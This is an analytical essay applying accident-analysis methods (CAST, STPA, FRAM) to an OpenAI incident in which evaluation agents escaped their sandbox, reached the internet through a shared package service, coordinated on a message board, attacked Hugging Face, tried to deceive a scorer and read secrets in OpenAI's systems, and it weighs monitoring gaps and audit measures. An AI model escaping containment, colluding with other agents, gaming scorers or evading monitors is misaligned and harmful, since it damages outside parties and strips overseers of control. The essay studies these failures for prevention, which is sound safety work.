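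The investigation provides much weaker evidence about the people involved. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

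Critics objected to these terms. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, says the investigation covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure probably reveals more about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points out that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders can access their systems. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

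The article describes the scope as a single week, which matches most of the evidence the researchers read but not the formal terms. The critics are still right about the main gap, which is that a study of agents' behaviour cannot explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June or restarted evaluations on 7 July.

The shortage of time also affected the findings about the agents. The researchers could read the logs only at OpenAI's offices, and there were too many for three people to read, so they relied on AI models to analyse them. Wijk told the newspaper that the models were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. Ajeya Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves, so the findings might have changed again with more time.

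### Applying CAST

CAST, the STAMP method for past accidents, has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts, including the loss, the hazard, and the constraint that should have prevented the hazard.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to enforce the constraint.
3. Examine each controller's part in the accident: its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it believed, what feedback it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
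4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements and make someone responsible for carrying them out.

OpenAI's report does not follow CAST, so the CAST analysis here is an interpretation of the published facts. It identifies controllers by role because OpenAI names few of the teams involved.

The main loss was the damage to Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI also lost control of part of its own research infrastructure. The hazard was that agents without the usual safeguards could reach the internet and one another. The constraint was that the sandbox should prevent both. Agents could violate this constraint from May onwards, so the hazard existed for weeks before the loss.

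**Research staff** set the tasks and decided which safeguards to use. They switched off the usual safeguards to measure full capability, as in the tests at Irregular. They believed that the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested, would contain the agents, but they had little feedback that could have corrected this belief. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. A monitor that only raised alerts would not have changed what the test measured, so the wish to measure full capability does not explain its absence. Workload may be part of the reason. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

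Platform staff had to supply agents with software without giving them open access to the internet. They had good reason to think the package service was safer than letting every sandbox contact outside sites directly, but the service also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. If the staff thought of it only as a source of software, they would have watched for faulty downloads and outages, not for messages between agents. OpenAI's investigators later found a file that an agent had written to the service on 20 April, more than three weeks before the first message.

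**The on-call responders** of 27 June are the hardest to explain, because the feedback they received was mostly correct. They knew which evaluation was responsible and knew about the message board and the route into the network. Another monitor might not have changed their advice. They may have thought that an agent in a hacking test was bound to do suspicious things, or that the outer limits of the sandbox still held. They may also have had no rule that required a stop when agents began to coordinate. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A CAST analyst would interview the responders and ask what they would have needed to see before recommending a stop.

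**The leaders of the July response** were responsible for containing the damage. They saw that agents had compromised a service, and they had it repaired. Their understanding was accurate but incomplete, because they did not know about the board that two other groups had seen. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. That is fair for the company as a whole, but CAST requires analysts to ask who in the company knew. One team had seen the internet access in May, but the people who needed this information in July apparently did not have it.

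In the fourth step, this looks like a six-week failure of handover. Each group dealt with its own piece of evidence, and nobody seems to have combined the pieces. It is also unclear who decided to restart the evaluations. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules left some doubt.

The public record has too little detail to take the analysis much further. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report lacks self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says that the report focuses on technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Until it publishes that review, outsiders can identify the decisions that mattered but can only guess at most of the reasons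 for them.

### Would the new rules have worked?

OpenAI now requires an AI system to monitor agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models have tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. A pause could therefore start as late as an hour after detection.

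OpenAI's table of events allows a rough check of these limits. On 11 July, agents first obtained confidential settings from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC. By 05:04 they had posted login details from those servers to the message board, and at 16:07 they first ran a command on the servers. If the monitor had detected only the theft of the settings, a pause an hour later would have come too late to protect the login details but more than ten hours before the first command.

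Under the old process, responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. A one-hour limit would have prevented this if staff could have stopped every relevant run at once. OpenAI is still developing tools for that.

It is less certain that the new rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had already traced the activity to an authorised test, so they did not need more time to find out what was happening. If staff count such an alert as false, they can follow the new rule and still let the run continue. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, which is to include unauthorised coordination between agents. The list addresses the June decision better than a faster alert does, because responders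 would know from it that coordination matters even when it happens inside a hacking test.

### What people could have known at the time

The sequence looks alarming because the outcome is now known. On 27 June, the responders were handling an alert from a hacking test, where suspicious activity is normal. Suppose a laboratory gets 200 such alerts a year and two of them come before a real escape. Staff who let every run continue would be right 99 per cent of the time, and their experience would give them little reason to change.

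Better judgement about individual alerts may therefore be hard to achieve. A rule that limits the disruption from stopping is more realistic. If each pause in this example delayed a test by two hours, pausing after every alert would add 400 hours of delay a year, spread over many runs. That may be reasonable if it catches two escapes, and managers can decide whether to accept the delay without knowing which alerts are dangerous.

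Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the accident either. The package service would still have had undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI would still have wanted to test its new research model. A stop would have helped only if it had led staff to investigate the message board and delay later tests. The decision to resume on 7 July seems more important, because by then OpenAI had evidence of a serious compromise and could have kept the evaluations off while it investigated the agents' behaviour.

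OpenAI judges its own staff slightly more harshly in the companion post than in the technical report. The report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have". CAST gives little support to "should have" until investigators know what each person saw and what the rules required.

Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its monitors. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says that, for this retrospective analysis, it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the result shows that the monitor can now detect an accident like this one, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor available in early July would have done so.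 OpenAI also does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period, and that number would affect whether anyone acted on the alert.

### Why the repair was incomplete

CAST explains what individual controllers knew, while FRAM shows more clearly how the package service, the training runs and the evaluations affected one another over two months. The couplings in this table are again an interpretation of OpenAI's account.

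| From | To | What passed between them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Training | A package service that all runs could use (Resource) | Agents in training could leave messages and reach the internet |
| Training | Evaluation | A new research model (Input) | The model tended to probe its surroundings and use improvised channels |
| Tooling | Evaluation | The rebuilt package service (Resource) | Agents found new flaws and started another board |
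| Evaluation | Monitoring | Agents' activity (Input) | Hostile actions looked like part of the test |
| Monitoring | Incident response | An alert (Input) | Staff traced the alert to an evaluation and let it run |
| Incident response | Tooling | Repairs (Input) | Staff closed the known routes and cleared the board |
| Incident response | Evaluation | Clearance to resume (Precondition) | Tests restarted before staff understood the agents' communication |

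The coupling from tooling to training is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI trained several new research models in May and June, while agents could use the unintended channel. One of these models later drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which helps a model handle long tasks. Some training tasks were broken or lacked the tools they needed, and agents sometimes received rewards for getting around these problems. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared data through unauthorised channels.

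The July repair addressed the package service but not what the model had learned. Clearing the message board deleted the old notes, but the model could still tend to look for such a board and use it. In the FRAM diagram, incident response is coupled to tooling and evaluation but not to training. An analyst who noticed this gap could have asked on 5 July which models had trained while the channel was open, and the answer would have included the model that OpenAI was about to test again.

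Nobody knows how much difference this training made. OpenAI thinks it probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, but neither of its two accounts includes a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the channel. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also joined the board and the attack. The training may have mattered most for the few agents that started the board, since agents that joined later only had to find it.

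The evaluation's tasks also contributed to the accident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Broken tasks are common in AI research and usually only make scores less accurate. Here they also gave persistent agents a reason to keep searching for another way out.

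Functional resonance fits the part of the accident where a few broken tasks, a shared login, a persistent model and a quick restart combined, since each might have caused little trouble alone. It fits the agents' discovery of new security flaws less well, because that goes far beyond the normal variability of a software service. STPA suits that part better because its loss scenarios can include hostile behaviour. Neither method would have revealed the particular flaws, which only security testing could have found.

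### Comparing the accident with the June analysis

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis of a generic laboratory in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the accident, so we can compare their hazards, scenarios and patterns with events they could not have known about.

| June analysis | The accident | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | Agents found unknown flaws in a service on which the sandbox depended | Close |
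| The AI acts faster than people can intervene | Agents read 956 secrets between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop them | Close |
| The AI influences the tests or training data used to judge it | Agents tried to deceive the scorer, and some cheating earned rewards in training | Close, though not through the codebase |
| Staff have correct feedback but do not stop the agent | Responders knew about the board on 27 June and let the run continue | Close |
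| Nobody is named to pause a model across the company | OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop and restart runs | Possible |
| A new model works under controls that suit an older one | OpenAI tested an unusually persistent research model in a shared environment | Partial |
| Automated filters decide what people see | Security alerts reached people, while the monitors of agents' reasoning were not running | Poor |
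| Several controls gradually weaken together | OpenAI's account does not show whether this happened | Unknown |

The number of close matches is encouraging but easy to overrate, because Carlucci and colleagues wrote their hazards broadly. One of them, a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities, would fit almost any serious accident with a capable agent. Their scenarios about people are more informative. A laboratory that had used them in June might have asked what would happen if responders understood an alert and still did nothing, or who would have to approve a restart, and both questions bear directly on the events of 27 June and 7 July.

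The analysis would have been less likely to lead anyone to examine the package service. Carlucci and colleagues included one coding agent in their control structure, so the diagram does not show messages between agents in different runs. In their FRAM model, infrastructure is a background function, but in the accident the agents changed the infrastructure and then used it to affect other runs.

They had some of the necessary information. Their description of the generic laboratory includes communication between copies of a model as a recognised risk, and they quote Anthropic's admission that models will discover unmonitored channels. They also cite OpenAI's report that agents had called on other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. They left out shared services because they decided to keep the diagrams small. A laboratory could add a shared service to its own diagram without much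 work and ask who can write to it.

Carlucci and colleagues also assumed substantial monitoring, which was broadly true of OpenAI's internal coding work. But the accident happened during evaluations, when staff had switched off safeguards and the monitors of agents' reasoning were not running. Carlucci and colleagues mentioned evaluations only briefly, as work that agents do inside restricted sandboxes, and did not discuss what would protect the company if a sandbox failed while the other safeguards were off. The tests at Irregular had the same weakness, although their sandbox was open from the start.

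Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer, which leaves out Hugging Face both as a victim and as a source of feedback. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and published an account before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A control structure that included outside organisations would have needed a feedback arrow from them to the developer, and someone there to receive their reports. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether its own data was safe. Someone responsible for receiving outside reports might also have asked whether the attack had come from OpenAI.

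## How reliable are these methods, and do they prevent accidents?

Some of the hazards in the June 2026 analysis closely matched the OpenAI accident, but one team produced that analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They call this a standard property of qualitative methods, which are meant to let others check an analyst's judgements rather than to remove the need for judgement. That is fair, but a laboratory would still want to know how much its results depend on who does the analysis.

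There are three separate questions here: whether analysts agree, whether a method finds hazards that other methods miss, and whether accidents become rarer. Two analysts can agree because they both missed the same hazard, and even a complete list of hazards prevents no accidents if managers ignore it. The best evidence is on agreement, and the weakest is on accidents.

### Do analysts agree?

Adam Hulme, Paul Salmon and colleagues, many at Australia's University of the Sunshine Coast, have run a series of tests on systems methods. The most detailed is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), which compares CAST with two other accident analysis methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. Analysts using AcciMap, which goes back to Rasmussen, place causes on the levels of a system and draw links between them. Analysts using the newer AcciNet start from a network of tasks.

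Thirty people who worked in safety or human factors received some training in each method and practised on a ferry disaster. They then spent an hour per method analysing a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. Four weeks later they repeated the process. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants with one another.

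For CAST, participants received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 causes. They assigned each cause to a link and then chose the type of failure from a standard list. When two analyses gave the same answer, the researchers counted a hit (H). An answer that appeared in only one of them was a miss (M) or a false alarm (FA), and one that both had passed over was a correct rejection (CR). The overall score was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

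*(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))*

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For example, two analysts might put 10 of the 17 causes on the same link and the other 7 on different links. That gives 10 hits, 7 misses, 7 false alarms and 214 correct rejections, for a score of 0.56.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
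|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The researchers regarded a score of 0.8 as strong, and no method scored close to that. Agreement between analysts was highest with CAST, possibly because everyone started with the same control structure and a fairly simple list of failures. Oddly, analysts using CAST agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with their own earlier work. This may be because the ten people in that comparison were experienced and had already had a second round of training.

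The participating analysts agreed more about where a cause belonged than about what kind of failure it was. Agreement on where causes belonged exceeded 80 per cent in 14 of 90 comparisons between analysts, while agreement on the type of failure exceeded 80 per cent in only three.

A laboratory should probably expect less agreement than this, because its analysts would have to find the causes and draw the control structure themselves. On the other hand, the participants had only an hour, while analysts at a laboratory would have weeks and could talk to each other. Only two participants had rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high before the training.

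*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises two smaller studies that also found differences between analysts' results. In one, researchers compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causes identified overlapped by 65 per cent between the CAST analyses, 38 per cent between the AcciMap analyses, and as little as 8 per cent between the two methods. In the other, three teams applied AcciMap to the same healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

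*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two network-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. It measured whether an analyst's results were consistent over time and whether they matched a benchmark. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods were only weakly to moderately consistent and accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. The study did not measure how closely two people using STPA would agree, and the CAST scores are only a rough guide to that.

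CAST was no more accurate. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared practitioners' analyses with experts' in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and again found a weak to moderate match. They concluded that systems methods for analysing accidents need more research before people can use them with confidence.

These tests measure how closely trained newcomers reproduce an expert's analysis. This is useful to know, but if a participant noticed a real hazard that the experts had overlooked, the scoring would count it as a false alarm.

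One remedy for disagreement is to combine several people's analyses. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that Net-HARMS reached high validity when they pooled participants' analyses. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses also adds up their false alarms. Which of these matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. At a laboratory, checking a hazard that turns out to be harmless might take an afternoon, whereas missing a real one could let agents into another company's servers. I expect most safety teams would accept the extra checking.

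The scores therefore matter much more if a laboratory uses STPA to show that nothing is missing than if it uses STPA only to find questions to investigate. A regulator should not accept a single analysis as proof that a company has found its main hazards.

### STPA and FRAM on the same system

*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of these methods. Four analysts each applied one method (STPA, FRAM, Net-HARMS or EAST-BL) to hazardous manual work in the same imaginary workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best overall score.

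This comparison is weak evidence that STPA is the better method. Each method had only one analyst, so the difference in results could come from the analysts rather than the methods, and the other tests show how much people differ. The comparison may also have favoured STPA, which produces itemised lists that are easy to check against a benchmark. FRAM analysts spend much of their effort on how variations combine, and a count of matching risks might not capture much of that work.

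Engineers have made similar comparisons using machines. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, Sun and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM, HAZOP and FMEA to a car's automatic braking system and found advantages and disadvantages in each. Two other studies concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards of autonomous ships. A study of mobile robots found STPA better than bow-tie analysis but recommended using both. Studies in this literature usually recommend combining methods, which is sensible advice but hard to prove wrong.

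Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and FRAM on the same generic laboratory, and the results overlap a good deal. With both methods they found slow monitoring and an AI that influences the tests used to judge it. For both problems, STPA identified the danger and FRAM described how it could develop. But the same team did both analyses and aligned the FRAM functions with the STPA control structure, so some of the overlap comes from how the analyses were set up.

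*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is a better sign that STPA can find something new. Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety case for an untrusted AI agent that does research inside a company. The design relies partly on resetting the agent's memory between tasks. One unsafe control action he identifies is that the agent stores information in the company's files and so carries it past the reset. He also lists as a hazard that the agent sets up unauthorised communication channels. About a year later, OpenAI's agents used a package service in much this way, although they were passing notes between separate runs.

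Mylius wrote the entries before the accident, which makes them more convincing than a match somebody finds afterwards. But they are only two items in a long analysis, and a security engineer might have thought of both without STPA.

### Google's pilot

The most quoted evidence for STPA in a technology company comes from Google, which piloted the method on the reliability of its services. According to an account by Falzone and Thomas, cited by Mylius, two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. The analysis identified defects, and Falzone and Thomas judged that finding them at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

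If "part-time" meant half-time, the whole analysis took five person-months. That is little work for a company of Google's size, and it probably cost less than one major incident would. An AI laboratory could easily fund the same.

The benefit is harder to judge because advocates of the method estimated it in retrospect. People who know about an incident can easily recognise its cause in a list of defects. To prevent the incident, somebody would also have had to pick out that defect, believe it mattered and fix it in time. A correct finding does not guarantee action. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue. It would also help to know how many of the other defects the pilot found never caused trouble.

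The pilot was also about keeping services running. Outages are fairly frequent at a large company, and engineers usually understand them well afterwards. Preventing four of them is a good reason to try STPA on a laboratory's monitoring and access systems, but it is weaker evidence that STPA would work against an agent that looks for a way around those systems.

### Do accidents become rarer?

None of these studies compares accident rates in organisations that used STPA or FRAM with rates in similar organisations that did not. The experiments measure agreement and accuracy, and the Google estimate has no comparison group. STPA is common in aviation, defence and the car industry, which suggests that engineers there find it useful. But those industries also changed their equipment, training and regulation over the same years, so their safety records can't show what STPA contributed.

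FRAM studies rarely try to measure outcomes like these. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton cite a 2020 literature review by Patriarca and colleagues that covers work in aviation, healthcare, shipping and mining. A FRAM study usually produces a model of the work, a description of how it varies and some recommendations. The runway study, for instance, ended with advice to monitor everyday radio traffic. To show that this advice made runways safer, someone would have had to follow it and count the incursions before and after.

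A proper trial at AI laboratories is not currently realistic. If each laboratory averaged one serious accident every two years and the method halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 100 laboratory-years with the method and another 100 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are perhaps a handful of comparable companies, and their models change so fast that the first and last years of the trial would hardly involve the same technology.

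These methods cost so little that they may be worth using even without a trial, but the lack of one is a strong argument against claiming that a laboratory is safer because it has used them.

### Leveson and Hollnagel on everyday success

The inventors of STPA and FRAM disagree about what safety specialists should study. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the traditional goal that as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes adding Safety-II, the goal that as many things as possible go right. His best argument is that if one operation in 10,000 ends in an accident, an organisation that investigates only accidents learns nothing from the other 9,999, in which people made adjustments that worked. It may then forbid an adjustment that was keeping the system safe.

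Leveson replied in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*, that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature. Safety engineers, she argued, analyse hazards before a system runs instead of waiting for accidents, and they also study normal operation. Airlines, for example, routinely examine data from flights on which nothing went wrong.

She is right about good engineering practice, but less clearly right about AI laboratories, which have learned about their weaknesses mostly from accidents.

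The more serious objection to Safety-II is that success is poor evidence of safety. The space shuttle flew repeatedly with damaged seals before Challenger broke apart, and anyone who counted those flights as successes would have wrongly concluded that the damage was acceptable. Leveson proposes starting from losses and constraints instead. An engineer who started from the constraint that hot gas must never get past the seals would have treated every damaged seal as a warning, even when the flight ended safely. Analysts can also use losses and constraints to decide which variations to examine, since reviewers' work varies in many ways from day to day and most of those variations don't matter.

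Hollnagel's side can reasonably reply that FRAM analysts do not assume a successful routine is safe. They ask how the success came about, and asking this at NASA could have revealed how engineers had come to accept the damage. A constraint is also only as good as the analyst's understanding of the work. The constraint "a person reviews every change" can be met on paper even when the review takes three minutes, and the analyst has to watch or interview reviewers to find that out.

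An STPA analyst can also do those interviews, so I think the disagreement is about what analysts will notice in practice. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA scenarios provide a small test of this. They include a controller who trusts the agent too much because it has done well so far, one who stops reacting after many harmless alerts, and one who misses the important signal among routine data. All three scenarios are about ordinary work, and the team identified them without using FRAM.

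The STPA scenarios do not consider that the same pressures can loosen several checks at once. An analyst could show this in a control structure by drawing the policy team as a controller above the developers, reviewers and monitors. Carlucci and colleagues did not draw such a controller in their STPA diagram, and noticed the problem when they used FRAM. This evidence suggests that studying everyday work adds to control-based engineering, mainly by helping analysts draw a more accurate control structure. It gives no reason to drop losses and constraints, which FRAM analysts at a laboratory would also benefit from using.

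### Language models as analysts

All of these methods require a lot of writing, and analysts have begun to use language models for some of it. Mylius sees STPA's systematic procedure as an advantage because it lets models do more of the work that would otherwise fall to human experts.

In the June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues used models to draft and group the STPA scenarios, suggest FRAM couplings and patterns, help parse their description of the laboratory for STECA, and check findings against the sources. They do not report using a model to choose the losses or hazards. This division of labour is sensible because a mistake about losses affects everything that follows. But reviewers will find it much harder to notice that a good scenario is missing than to remove a bad one.

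Sujan and colleagues found such gaps when they asked Google Bard to build a FRAM model of emergency CT scans in an English hospital, from the doctor's request to the radiologist's report. The model's eight functions were reasonable but left out how the patient got from the emergency department to the scanner. One of the researchers, who knew the work, spotted the gap, and Bard then added three functions for the transfer. When they also told Bard to make sure that every aspect was the Output of some function, it improved the model but left many aspects unconnected.

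Bard's account of variability was weaker, concentrating on errors, misunderstandings and failures to follow guidelines. It largely missed the trade-offs that FRAM analysts look for, such as a radiologist delaying new requests to finish a difficult report without interruption. It did better when the researchers asked it to criticise the model as an experienced radiographer would, raising staff shortages and patients' anxiety. As an "independent safety expert", it recommended root cause analysis, a traditional technique. Sujan and colleagues suspect that language models lean towards older ideas because more has been published about them.

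They used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for a second case about aircraft on the ground at an airport. They had little expertise in this area and challenged the answers less. The resulting analysis had fewer organisational functions, and the proposed remedies were mostly measures such as more training, double-checking and better signs. The comparison is informal because the tools, cases and prompts all differed, but it is consistent with the worry that a model helps least when the analyst knows too little to correct it.

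Both models are now very old, and a current one would probably include the step of moving the patient. The researchers set out to explore possible uses and did not compare the models' performance with people's. They declare that Sujan runs a company that sells FRAM training and that Slater works with a non-profit group that supports FRAM users. They may therefore be unusually good at noticing when an answer only sounds like FRAM, but they may also be especially keen for more people to use the method.

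Better models may still miss the same hazards on every run. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hazards and five human analysts each independently find 60 of them. Together they would find about 99. If the laboratory instead used five runs of one model that also finds 60 hazards per run on average, but always misses the same 25, it could never find more than 75, even with more runs. Real analysts are less independent than in this example, since many have read the same handbook, but they have worked in different places.

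Repeated runs of a model might also agree closely, and so score well on reliability tests that people find difficult. That would show only that the model is consistent, including in what it misses.

An AI laboratory has a particular reason to worry about this, because the analyst may be a model closely related to the agent it is analysing. If neither has learned to treat a shared folder as a communication channel, the agent's developers will get no warning from the analysis. A model can also accept what it reads too readily, as the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face accident found when they used models to read the agents' logs.

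I would still use a model for this work, but only after people have written their own list. Analysts who see 250 fluent scenarios first will probably spend their time sorting them, just as a code reviewer who starts with the agent's explanation tends to check the explanation rather than the code. If people go first, the laboratory can also count what the model adds and misses. A model from another developer would be a useful second check, and so would an hour with the person who runs the package service.

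## What would a laboratory have to observe and disclose?

A laboratory would have to study its own records and have someone watch its staff at work to find out whether it has any of the four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues identified with FRAM. It would then have to decide how much of the result to disclose.

### Watching the work

Alert handling is a good place to start because it happens every day. An observer would sit with the outgoing shift and the incoming one, follow individual alerts until someone closes them, and write down what people tell each other but leave out of the handover note. Suppose staff fail to pass on something important in one handover in 20. With two shift changes a day, an observer who stayed for a week would have about an even chance of seeing this, and would need just over three weeks for a 90 per cent chance.

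People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so the observer should compare these notes with records from other weeks. If responders spend ten minutes on an alert while being observed, but the log shows they usually spend two, the log is the better guide to ordinary practice.

Interviews can show why people work as they do, but vague questions produce weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey on AI model use, which Anthropic had cited in a risk report. It thought the results showed little about overall risk because of the sample size and the framing and granularity of the questions, and because earlier METR research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. An engineer asked how often they dismiss alerts too quickly will probably also guess badly. The interviewer could instead open the last ten alerts the engineer dismissed and ask about each.

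The most useful records are the alert log, the code review history and the list of permission exceptions, and they are more informative together. For example, an analyst might find that a manager granted an agent extra access on Monday, that responders dismissed two alerts about that access on Wednesday, and that nobody withdrew the access when the task ended on Friday. Each person involved may have seen only one of these events.

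Records leave out conversations, and agents may be able to alter what is recorded. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. The logs an analyst relies on should therefore be stored where the agents cannot alter them.

### Who could do it

An internal safety team has the best access for finding problems, because its members can stay for months, read internal messages and understand the tools. But they would be reporting on colleagues, to managers who may want to release the next model soon, and they may have written the alert rules they are studying. These conflicts of interest would make it hard for them to convince outsiders that no problems remain.

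An outside auditor has more distance from the company, but the company usually chooses the auditor and often pays for the audit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This seems right, since an auditor with a large consulting contract could lose more by writing a harsh report than by missing a problem.

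Nonprofits can avoid some of this pressure. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it does not need fees from any laboratory. It still needs companies to invite it in, and concern about this affected parts of its report on the Hugging Face accident.

A public institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, does not need fees or future contracts and could compare several laboratories. Without legal powers, it would still need a laboratory's invitation. Engineers might also be less frank with officials if another part of the government could fine or sue their employer.

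Outsiders have so far relied heavily on documents and conversations. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk using existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence could show who is responsible for approving exceptions, but it is less likely to reveal patterns that may have gone unnoticed, such as night staff writing vaguer handover notes.

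Reports should make clear how closely the auditors looked. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a framework for this from AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The framework has four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell more thorough audits from less thorough ones.

### Five operational measures

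A few weeks of observation show how people work at one time. To notice drift, a laboratory also needs figures collected in the same way every month. Carlucci and colleagues propose five such figures but give no formulas, so the definitions below are only one way to make them precise.

| Measure | Possible definition | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Share of all agent activity that a monitor reads | Agents doing new kinds of work that no monitor covers |
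| Time from alert to intervention | Time from an alert until staff pause, restrict or stop the agent | Alert fatigue, or slower handovers and approvals |
| Agent-written changes per reviewer | Agent-written changes a day, divided by the people available to review them | Code volume growing faster than people can check it |
| Sampled review quality | Share of approved changes, chosen at random, in which a second reviewer finds a serious defect | Hasty review, or reviewers who rely on the agent's explanation |
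| Permission exceptions | Number of open exceptions and the age of each | Temporary access that has become permanent |

Monitoring coverage depends on what the laboratory counts as agent activity. OpenAI's figure of 99.9 per cent was for internal coding traffic, while the accident at Hugging Face began in evaluations where the monitors of agents' reasoning were not running. If evaluations made up 5 per cent of a laboratory's agent activity, the same monitoring would cover about 95 per cent of the total and miss the part with the fewest safeguards. A laboratory could also raise its coverage figure by using a simple monitor that scans all activity but can detect few problems.

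Averages can hide the slowest responses to alerts. If staff deal with 95 alerts in five minutes each and take ten hours over another five, the median is still five minutes. An alert that never leads to an intervention has no response time, so the average excludes it. OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, so that month's most important alert would have been left out. Staff could also improve the figure by closing difficult alerts as false alarms. A laboratory should report its longest delays and the number of serious alerts on which nobody acted, and have someone recheck a sample of those alerts.

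The number of changes per reviewer is easy to distort, even by accident. Five reviewers who receive 80 changes a day have 16 each. If engineers combine the changes in pairs, the figure falls to eight for the same amount of code. It also falls if managers count everyone with permission to approve code as a reviewer. Lines of code per hour of actual review would be harder to distort, though a short change to a permission rule can matter more than a thousand lines of documentation.

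Rechecking a sample of approved changes comes closest to measuring whether the control works, but the sample must be large. Suppose serious defects remain in 2 per cent of approved changes. A sample of 50 would then have a 36 per cent chance of containing none. To detect reliably that the rate had doubled to 4 per cent, the laboratory would need to recheck about 1,100 changes before the increase and 1,100 after it. Planting known defects would take less work, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. The second reviewer should see the code before the agent's explanation.

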